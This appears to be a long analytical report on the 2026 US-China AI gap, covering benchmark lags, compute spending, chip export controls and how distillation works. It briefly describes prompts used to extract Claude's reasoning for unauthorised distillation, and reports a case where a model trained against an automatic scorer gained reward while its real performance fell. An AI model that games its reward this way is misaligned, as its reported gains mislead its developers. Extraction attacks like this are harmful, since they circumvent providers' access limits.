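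Other measures still showed the gap closing. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, estimated in a report that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On 9 October 2026, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* reported a gap of about 3%, the lowest on record.

The 3% comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives its earlier figures as 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily linked the latest fall to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which came out in September. In late October, Artificial Analysis published a score of 32 for a version of V4.1 Flash on a new edition of its index, 45% lower than Claude Opus 5.5's score of 58. The percentage gap therefore depends heavily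 on which tests are used.

China Daily also quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who said that Chinese models had lagged by two or three years until DeepSeek's breakthrough and now lagged by two or three months. Epoch AI never found a lag of more than fourteen months, so Zhang probably overstates how much the lag has shrunk. In the same article, Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, acknowledged that Chinese models were weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use.

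The new edition of the index, version 5, tests those abilities heavily. Artificial Analysis launched it on 27 October, with 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. The share had been 45%, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) ("Chinese models have all dropped out of the top ten: has the AI gap widened again?"). These are the gaps on successive versions:

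| Date | Version | Leading Chinese model | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Earlier version | Kimi K2.5 | 4 |
| July 2026 | Version 4 | Kimi K3 | 3 |
| October 2026 | Version 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) | 12 |
| December 2026 | Version 5.0.2 | MiniMax-M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro (47) | 18 |

The gap grew to 12 points mostly because the tests changed. On version 4.3, which version 5 replaced, the best open-weight model had been only three points behind. K3.1 Pro did worst on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions (37% against 68% for Opus 5.5), and on scientific research tasks (34% against 63% for GPT-6 Astra). Yet it had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models work on a computer's command line.

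The 12-point gap may exaggerate the long-term difference if Chinese developers catch up on these tests as they did on earlier ones, a pattern SemiAnalysis describes. The science tasks already offer some support for this, as MiniMax's M3 solved fewer than 1% of them and its successor M4 solved 43%, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026).

The further increase to 18 points has a different cause, Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November. That model scored 65 on the index, seven points above October's leader. The best Chinese score rose by one point, which may not reflect a better model, since K3.1 Pro's own score went from 46 to 47 after Artificial Analysis updated some of the tests. On 8 December, 虎嗅网 reported that American models held the top ten places and that MiniMax-M4 was twelfth.

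Chinese models had also lost much of their price advantage. In July, K3 cost $0.94 per task on the index, about a third as much as Claude Fable 5. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored higher than MiniMax-M4 and cost less. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 per task, while MiniMax-M4 scored 47 at $1.74 (Artificial Analysis, *MiniMax-M4*). K3.1 Pro cost $3.68, and GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 and scored only 42. MiniMax-M4 was still far cheaper than Claude Opus 5.5, which had cost $10.04 per task in October.

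### The lag in late 2026

Measured in time, the gap is much smaller than 18 points might suggest. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 exactly 93 days earlier, so he probably counted from the release of the first American model that K3.1 Pro could not match.

Three months and 18 points can both be right, because a lag in days doesn't measure how far the leaders have moved beyond the level the follower has reached. The leaders moved unusually far that autumn, so Chinese developers may need much longer than three months to match Claude Fable 5.2.

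The ECI should track the gap over time better, because it does not jump whenever a test changes. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. K3's preliminary score of 158 is 16 points lower, or nearly fourteen months of progress at the average rate. But K3 dates from July, and the newer Chinese models K3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M4 are probably better, so the gap between the best models of late 2026 is likely to be smaller.

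The highest estimate of the autumn was nine months. It comes from Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a Tom's Hardware news analysis of 27 November whose full headline adds "by up to nine months". The figure is the upper limit of a possible future lag rather than a measurement, so it does not contradict Raschka's count. Dan Wang also gave nine months in November, as the top of his range for the existing lag.

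These estimates also cover different groups of models. Raschka and Mozilla looked at open-weight models, but Artificial Analysis lists MiniMax-M4 as proprietary, and Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights in October. At that point, the best models whose weights people could download scored 32, fourteen points below K3.1 Pro. The US lead over Chinese models that people could run on their own machines was therefore much larger than its lead over the best Chinese models.

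### What unreleased American models add

All these lags are counted from release or announcement dates, so they leave out the six weeks when only Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz judged in July that K3 was still solidly behind Mythos Preview, which was announced in April, so he put the minimum lag at three months. That minimum rises to almost five months if the count starts in February, when Anthropic's staff already had the model.

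This correction is too large if Moonshot also held K3 back. A fair comparison would use the dates when each company first had a working model, and Moonshot must have had K3 for some time before 16 July. It cannot have had the finished model for very long, since K3's training data reportedly runs into early 2026. Chinese companies may wait less than American ones. Mowshowitz says that DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it was usable, with known faults that the company fixed only in a later version. Unreleased models would add nothing to the lag if both sides waited equally long, and the full six weeks in this case if Moonshot released K3 immediately.

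Chinese companies have unreleased models too. IT之家 reported that on 5 December Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, said the company was already working on M4.1. He expected it to narrow the gap with Claude Opus 5.5 but would not promise that it would do better than Opus. Customers had been able to use Opus 5.5 since at least October.

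## How much of the gap does computing power explain?

Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, so one would expect them to be further behind than they are. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI's advantage was larger. The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months. Distillation and open-source work may help explain why the lag is this short, but how much they need to explain depends on how long a lag the difference in compute alone would produce.

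### Spending and chips

Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*, a graphic based on Epoch AI's data, separates compute for research, which includes training, from compute for serving users:

| Company | Period | Research compute | Serving compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All of 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $0.14 billion | $0.04 billion |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $0.18 billion | $0.01 billion |

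The Chinese figures cover only part of the year. Scaled up to twelve months, they come to about $620 million, an eleventh of Anthropic's $6.8 billion. Anthropic's figures are also uncertain, because Epoch AI took them from press reports of the company's projections.

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. MiniMax and Z.ai together were therefore nearly two years behind Anthropic in spending, a much longer lag than in capability. Chips came to offer more computing power per dollar over those two years, which probably explains part of the difference. The comparison also covers only part of Chinese AI, because Epoch AI has no such breakdown for DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba.

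American spending rose steeply in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Comparable Chinese figures are scarce. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in one year. Much of the $650 billion pays for data centres that serve other companies, so the total overstates what the four American companies spend on their own models.

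Chip counts give a similar result. Researchers measure stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about two million. Google DeepMind alone may have had between one million and 2.5 million.

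China's largest data centres are also much smaller than America's. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a campus in Inner Mongolia run by Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated the campus's computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Only two other Chinese sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed that capacity. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much.

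### What developers use compute for

News stories about cheap Chinese models usually give the cost of the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, a tenth of its "speculative guesstimate" for OpenAI's o1. But most research compute is used for experiments. Before a long run, researchers train many smaller models to find out which data, designs and settings work, and whether an improvement in a small model also holds in a large one. Epoch AI estimates that final runs account for about 12% of MiniMax's research compute, excluding video models, which is similar to OpenAI's share. A company that copied a rival's final recipe would avoid most of its research compute, but MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final runs, which suggests that they cannot simply copy.

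The Chinese companies are furthest behind in the compute they use to serve customers. With spending scaled to a full year as before, Anthropic spent about seven or eight times as much as MiniMax and Z.ai combined on research, but about 37 times as much on serving. Some of the serving gap may reflect weak demand rather than a shortage of chips. MiniMax and Z.ai put most of their compute into research, which helps them keep up in capability but leaves less for serving customers, which brings in the money to buy more chips.

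### Three ways to keep up with less compute

A developer with less compute can invent better methods, copy methods that others have published or leaked, or train on a rival's outputs. For each of these, Epoch AI asks whether it helps the side with less compute more than the other side. If a new technique doubles what both sides get from their chips, a tenfold gap remains tenfold.

Poorer developers may invent more. Having fewer resources forces them to look for savings, and DeepSeek found two that became well known: a design that reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. Poorer developers can also take more risks. A failed idea wastes much less money in a small training run than in one many times larger, so the richest companies may prefer familiar methods.

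Epoch AI thinks the advantages of richer companies are greater. Testing ideas takes compute, so a richer company can test more of them. Some inventions also help more at larger scale, including the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Richer companies can also hire better researchers. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living.

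Companies with more compute also have a stronger record of innovation. Google and OpenAI developed modern Transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models. Epoch AI accepts that some of these ideas did not need much compute to discover, but considers it significant that compute-rich companies discovered them anyway. It concludes that developers with less compute probably innovate more slowly, if anything.

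Epoch AI also doubts that copying favours poorer companies, because rich companies can copy them just as easily. Training on a rival's outputs is the kind of copying that most helps the poorer side, since it gives that side the benefit of models it could not afford to build. Epoch AI guesses that this shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it.

The test gives the right ratio between the two sides' compute but can give the wrong lag in months. Suppose one side always has a tenth of the other's compute, both use equally good methods, and compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has. The side with less compute then reaches any given level log(10)/log(4) years after the other, or about 20 months. If shared improvements in method also triple the effective compute both sides get from each chip every year, total effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the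 lag falls to log(10)/log(12) years, or about 11 months, even though the ratio is still ten to one.

On these assumptions, compute would account for a lag somewhat longer than the one Epoch AI measured, and distillation and other advantages would have to explain a difference of a few months instead of more than a year. The tripling is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that Chinese developers learn new methods as soon as American ones do. They probably learn them later, so other sources of help may matter more than this estimate implies.

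### American export controls

US controls on chip exports to China began in October 2022 and now ban sales of the most powerful AI chips. Their effect depends heavily on which chips they cover. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million H200s, an older Nvidia chip, in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Until November 2026, the controls mainly restricted where chips could be located, so a Chinese company could generally rent the same chips in a data centre abroad. The Commerce Department then issued a rule to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the department to release it.

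Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the terms, which took effect on 19 November:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
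- The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 760 H100s, in one data centre or several linked ones.
- Data centres that already provide this much must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions".
- Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the department sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from there. American-owned buyers that meet certain conditions are exempt.

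The threshold is low, at less than 1% of the Horinger campus. The rule also formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. The department is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the terms could still change.

### Smuggling, renting and Chinese chips

Smuggling can only be estimated roughly, and Epoch AI's range for the total through 2025 is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, since customs records can disagree for other reasons.

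Smuggling and renting can overlap. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. American authorities are investigating whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. According to McGuire, the White House alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

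Renting may have become the larger source. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"), citing the South China Morning Post, put the compute that China reaches remotely at about one million H100-equivalents in 2026, with a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Both figures predate the new rule, which targets this supply.

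Huawei cannot yet replace the computing power that China loses under the rule. Its 910C chip delivers about three-quarters of the performance of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 deliver about two and a half times as much as the H100. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei's output this year to be about 4% of Nvidia's, measured in total compute. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

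Chinese chips also come with software that Epoch AI calls bug-prone and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. Developers can still train large models on Chinese chips, but at a higher cost. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

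### Do the controls work?

The effect of export controls on China's compute is clearer than their effect on its models. At the end of 2025, chips bought by Chinese companies made up just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the top American cloud companies owned. Epoch AI found that this share had been falling. The scale of smuggling also suggests that the controls limit China's compute, because few companies would pay smugglers if domestic chips were as good and as plentiful. Brookings points out that a lack of money also limits Chinese companies' compute, especially for startups.

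Chinese executives disagree about the effect. Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI identifies as Z.ai's chief executive, said of American and Chinese AI that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening." His remark is more believable because it is awkward for the head of an AI company to admit, though he might also hope that it brings more state support. In August 2025 a Huawei executive took the opposite view, that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei has an interest in making that claim because it sells the chips meant to replace Nvidia's, and the claim is hard to reconcile with output of a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

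The effect on models is less clear, since the lag has not steadily increased while the controls have been in force. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that the overall compute gap has not changed much either, though it has little data on companies' total budgets. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that benchmarks were the wrong measure. It predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025, but that having more chips would still let the United States use AI far more. The first prediction proved wrong on Epoch AI's index, where the best Chinese model ended the year nearly nine points behind.

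The new rule should be a better test, because it cuts off a large source of compute at a known date. Models released in the next few months will provide little evidence, since developers will have trained many of them on chips they rented before the cutoff. Anthropic argues that tighter controls could help democracies secure a commanding lead by 2028. Anthropic would gain from any rule that weakens its Chinese competitors, and Nvidia would gain from being allowed to sell to them.

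### Could AI-assisted research widen the gap?

Leading companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments. If this speeds up research, the company with the best model and the most chips to run it should extend its lead even if the compute gap stays the same. In April 2026, Epoch AI described such gains as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" but expected that to change within a few years.

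In October, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. This doesn't measure how much more the researchers discover. Newer chips also helped the world's capacity to run agents grow 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold, and China has the most trouble buying the newest chips.

By Epoch AI's own test, AI-assisted research should favour the richer side. Chinese researchers can use agents too, but theirs run on weaker models and fewer chips, unless they get access to American ones. If agents produce ideas faster than people can test them, experiments become the bottleneck, and American companies also have more compute to run them. But discoveries made with agents can leak or be copied like any others, and a leader that makes discoveries faster gives its rivals more to copy.

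The results so far fit the argument but do not confirm it. American models pulled ahead unusually fast in the autumn of 2026, when researchers were relying heavily on agents. But OpenAI and Anthropic were also increasing their spending on compute three- or fourfold a year, which could have produced the same jump. A lead that keeps growing by more than the difference in compute can explain would be stronger evidence.

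## What is distillation, and what can it transfer?

When a company with less compute trains on a rival's outputs, its gains depend on which outputs it can see and which abilities they can transfer. A model trained only on another model's text can come close to that model at competition mathematics, but it gains much less on subjects the text does not cover.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

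Engineers first used distillation to shrink their own models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted a small network that behaved like a large one but cost less to run. They saw that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers contain information. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times higher than the chance it gives to a carrot. A small model trained only on the label "BMW" doesn't receive that information.

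The same holds for a language model, which gives every possible next token a score, z. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, so the unlikely tokens count for more in training. Suppose a model must complete "She drove to work in her ..." and knows only three words:

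| Word | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 5 | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| truck | 2 | 4.7% | 24.5% |
| carrot | −1 | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The training software compares the teacher's probabilities, p, with the student's, q, using the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two match:

H(p, q) = −Σ_i p_i ln q_i

One student might match the teacher's probabilities exactly, while another swaps those of "truck" and "carrot". If the only target is the word "car" from the training text, both students have the same loss (−ln 0.95, or about 0.05), so training doesn't correct the swap. Against the teacher's probabilities at T = 3, the matching student has a loss of 0.83 and the other has 0.99, so training pushes the second student to rank "truck" above "carrot".

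Hinton and colleagues found that it helps to include the correct answer as well, usually with a much smaller weight:

loss = a · T² · H(p, q) + (1 − a) · (−ln q_correct)

The student's probability in the last term uses T = 1. The factor T² compensates for the higher temperature, which weakens the training signal from the teacher by roughly that factor.

On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. When the small network also learned from the probabilities the large one assigned to each possible digit, it made 74 errors. In another trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After they adjusted a single number that had made "3" too unlikely an answer, the small network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" when shown other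 digits.

### Learning from text alone

A rival usually can't do this with a closed model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) explains that a company selling access over the internet can hide its model's next-token probabilities, design and training data. In the example above, a rival who repeated the request would see "car" 95 times in 100 and "carrot" about once in 420, so recovering the probabilities for a single word would take hundreds of requests.

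Instead, the rival fine-tunes the student on the teacher's text, treating each token as the correct one. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) argues that this still counts as distillation, because a large set of answers roughly reflects the teacher's probabilities for whole answers. Epoch AI calls this use of the word common but inaccurate. A practical advantage of training on text is that the two models can have entirely different designs.

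The best public account of how to do it comes from Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, who ran more than 1,000 experiments in total to find out what works at each step:

1. Collect questions. The team tried 62 sources across coding, mathematics and science, and found that one or two good sources worked better than a mixture of sixteen.
2. Filter the questions. Keeping the hardest coding questions, and the mathematics questions that drew the longest answers, raised average scores by about four and six points over a random selection.
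3. Ask the teacher. Sixteen answers to each question gave a much larger dataset without any new questions.
4. Filter the answers. Surprisingly, discarding answers that looked wrong brought no significant benefit, so the team kept them all.
5. Fine-tune the student on what remains.

A 7-billion-parameter student trained on 1.2 million examples scored 53% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and 54% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. In the team's own tests, DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 15 points lower on AIME and 20 on GPQA. DeepSeek had reported 49% for that model on GPQA, so the real gap on that test may be closer to five points.

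### Answers, reasoning, tool use and grades

What the student learns depends heavily on the kind of text it is trained on. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the same 14-billion-parameter model separately on two sets of answers from one larger teacher. Answers given without lengthy reasoning raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 13% to 16%, while answers with the full reasoning written out raised it from 13% to 52%. The full reasoning gives the student the steps, checks and corrections that lead to the final answer, as well as the answer itself.

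This gives companies a reason to hide their models' reasoning, and rivals a reason to try to extract it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling its models. It describes prompts asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out. The resulting text may not match the steps Claude actually took, but it could still be useful for training.

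Records of tool use show how a model works over many steps. If the teacher is repairing a program, the record might show it opening a file, running a test, reading the error message, editing a line and running the test again. The student learns which command to give after each reply from the computer. These records are valuable because Chinese models have been weakest at this sort of agent work.

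The teacher can also grade the student's answers. The student writes several, the teacher scores them, and the scores become rewards in reinforcement learning. Because the teacher does not supply the answers, the student may find better ones than the teacher would have written.

Developers use their own models as graders too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on its R1 model, describes how the company had its V3 model judge pairs of answers and used 66,000 of these judgements to train an automatic scorer. According to the report, with too much training against the scorer, the rewards of the model being trained kept rising while its results on programming contests got worse.

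### From imitating ChatGPT to distilling R1

Early imitation models picked up the original model's style more than its ability. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But fine-tuning did not improve the models' scores on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, and sometimes lowered them. In one answer about reinforcement learning, an imitation model followed ChatGPT's structure of an overview, a list and a closing summary, but its explanation was completely wrong.

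The researchers did find that starting from a stronger model and copying one narrow skill both helped far more than adding imitation data. After training on about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of a factual quiz, the student came close to ChatGPT on that quiz.

DeepSeek's results in January 2025 were much better. The company used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned several open models on them, including four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen. It did no reinforcement learning on these models.

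| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
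| GPT-4o, for comparison | not public | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The largest student kept most of R1's ability. The smallest beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, but its GPQA score of 33.8% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. A small model can apparently learn a method for solving competition problems more easily than it can store graduate-level science knowledge.

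Distillation also worked better than applying reinforcement learning directly to a smaller model. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone for over 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. Producing the 800,000 examples took about 5,000 hours of chip time, while the reinforcement learning and other training behind R1 took 142,000. Neither figure includes training the base models.

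These results are compatible with those of 2023. R1's student models were trained on roughly four billion tokens, by Epoch AI's estimate, more than 25 times as many as the ChatGPT imitators. They also started from better models and were tested in the subjects they had been trained on, mainly mathematics, code and science. All these differences are in line with what Gudibande and colleagues had said would help.

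Epoch AI describes R1's student models as having learned from R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's report describes ordinary fine-tuning on text. If the report is right, a rival with access only to a closed model's text might get similar results, provided the text included the model's reasoning.

### Does the skill carry over to other tasks?

Huan and colleagues tested this by training two copies of the 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics questions. One copied a teacher's written reasoning. The other used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The average scores were:

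| Tests | Before training | After copying reasoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Copying and reinforcement learning both taught the model mathematics, but copying cut its score on conversation, following instructions and similar tasks by more than half. Copying also lowered its coding score from 29.7% to 21.9%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6%. Copying changed the model's internal workings and word choice much more than reinforcement learning did.

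A developer could probably avoid much of this damage. The experiment used only mathematics questions, whereas DeepSeek mixed in writing, role-playing and other general material. Some scores, such as 2.3% on a test of spotting invented facts, were so low that the model may have been answering in the wrong format. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that fine-tuning first improves reasoning on unfamiliar problems but harms it if continued too long, and that reinforcement learning afterwards mainly restored what the model had lost. Stopping fine-tuning earlier could therefore help too.

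### Can a student overtake its teacher?

A student model that only copies its teacher usually performs worse than the teacher. In some recent experiments, the student did at least as well as its teacher through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. Ordinary fine-tuning shows the student good answers, but this method also corrects the student's own mistakes. It is also more efficient than reinforcement learning, which often gives only one reward for a whole answer, because every token receives a score.

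Alibaba used ordinary distillation and then this method to make small Qwen3 models from its large ones. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), this took a tenth of the chip time of the company's full four-stage training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that one model scored 74.4% on AIME 2024 after distillation that took 1,800 hours of chip time, and 67.6% after reinforcement learning that took 17,920 hours.

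Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, went further and produced a student that beat its teachers. They made specialist copies of a small Qwen model and improved each one by reinforcement learning in its own field. They then trained the original model to go beyond the specialists:

log(student) = log(teacher) + (λ − 1) · [log(teacher) − log(original)]

If λ is 1, the student is trained to match the teacher. If λ is larger, the student moves further in the direction that reinforcement learning moved the teacher. For example, if reinforcement learning had raised a token's probability from 20% to 40%, the student's target with a λ of 1.5 would be about 57%, before rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 100%. The resulting student outperformed every specialist in mathematics and coding.

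A student can also outperform a larger teacher. In *Dr. OPD* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained only to copy a 4-billion-parameter teacher fell well short of it, but a small student could outperform its teacher when training also considered whether the student's own answers were right. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter student outperformed an 8-billion-parameter teacher on a single type of logic puzzle.

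These experiments used open models, whose probabilities anyone can read, and tasks with answers that a computer can check. A rival that has only a closed model's text cannot apply most of these methods directly, though Yang and colleagues mention versions that need no probabilities. The simplest way for the rival to surpass the teacher is to distil first and then do its own reinforcement learning.

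The strongest teacher is not always the best one. Guha and colleagues got better students from Alibaba's QwQ-32B than from R1, even though R1 scored 8 points higher on GPQA and 23 points higher on another science test. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares students of two equally accurate teachers, and the student whose teacher had learned to reason more briefly scored about two points lower. According to *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), very small students may be unable to follow a much larger model's reasoning at all. A rival therefore doesn't always need access to the best American model, and a company can make its outputs less useful to copiers by shortening the reasoning they contain.

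### The saving in compute and its limits

Epoch AI's guess that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs by several times rests on three comparisons, none of which measures the saving directly:

- R1's Qwen students matched models trained with several times more compute on GPQA, but with hundreds of times more or beyond on MATH. Epoch AI finds such a large difference suspicious and warns against relying on single benchmarks.
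- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers made other improvements as well, so distillation can explain at most part of the saving.
- OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks.

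The three comparisons use different measures (compute, tokens and parameters), and nobody knows exactly how to convert between them. OpenAI could also use its own models' probabilities, which a rival would not have. A saving of "several times" is therefore a reasonable guess for a broad range of abilities, but it could be much larger for one narrow skill and smaller for a model meant to do everything.

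A small student model loses some of its teacher's range of abilities. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the full range, and it notes that OpenAI's mini models often struggle to recall facts. This loss matters most for models that people run on their own machines, and less for a Chinese company's largest model, which may be as big as the American model it learns from.

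Public benchmarks can also overstate the ability of a distilled model of any size. Developers choose which questions to send to the teacher, and if those questions resemble a benchmark, the student will do better on that benchmark than on new kinds of work.

A developer still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning, especially for agents. The student must practise in simulated workplaces, such as a software project with tests to pass, and learn from its own failures. Building and running these simulations takes engineers and compute. DeepSeek said that reinforcement learning could have substantially improved its distilled models, and that going beyond existing abilities might require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A company can also prevent rivals from distilling its best model by keeping it private.

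### When distillation is unauthorised

Distillation itself is ordinary and legal. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate" and says leading American companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. Many open-weight models also have licences that let others distil them. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence, and Guha and colleagues openly used it as a teacher model.

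Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the terms of use for the teacher model or gets round limits on who can access it. American developers' terms commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese developer that used false accounts to collect training data from Claude for a rival model would break both the terms of use and the access limits. A customer in an approved country who collected the same data through an account in their own name would break only the terms of use.

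The position is less clear for text that other people have already published. Gudibande and colleagues built most of their dataset from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, without sending OpenAI any requests for them. Breaking a company's terms is also not automatically a crime. In April 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives recommended new laws with heavier civil and criminal penalties, according to *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, a report from ASIS, an association of security professionals.

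## What evidence is there that Chinese developers distil American models?

The evidence that Chinese developers collect answers from American models is strong, partly because some developers describe doing so in their own papers. The evidence that they trained their best-known models on those answers is weaker, because outsiders cannot see a company's training data and most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the dispute.

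### Accusations from OpenAI and Anthropic

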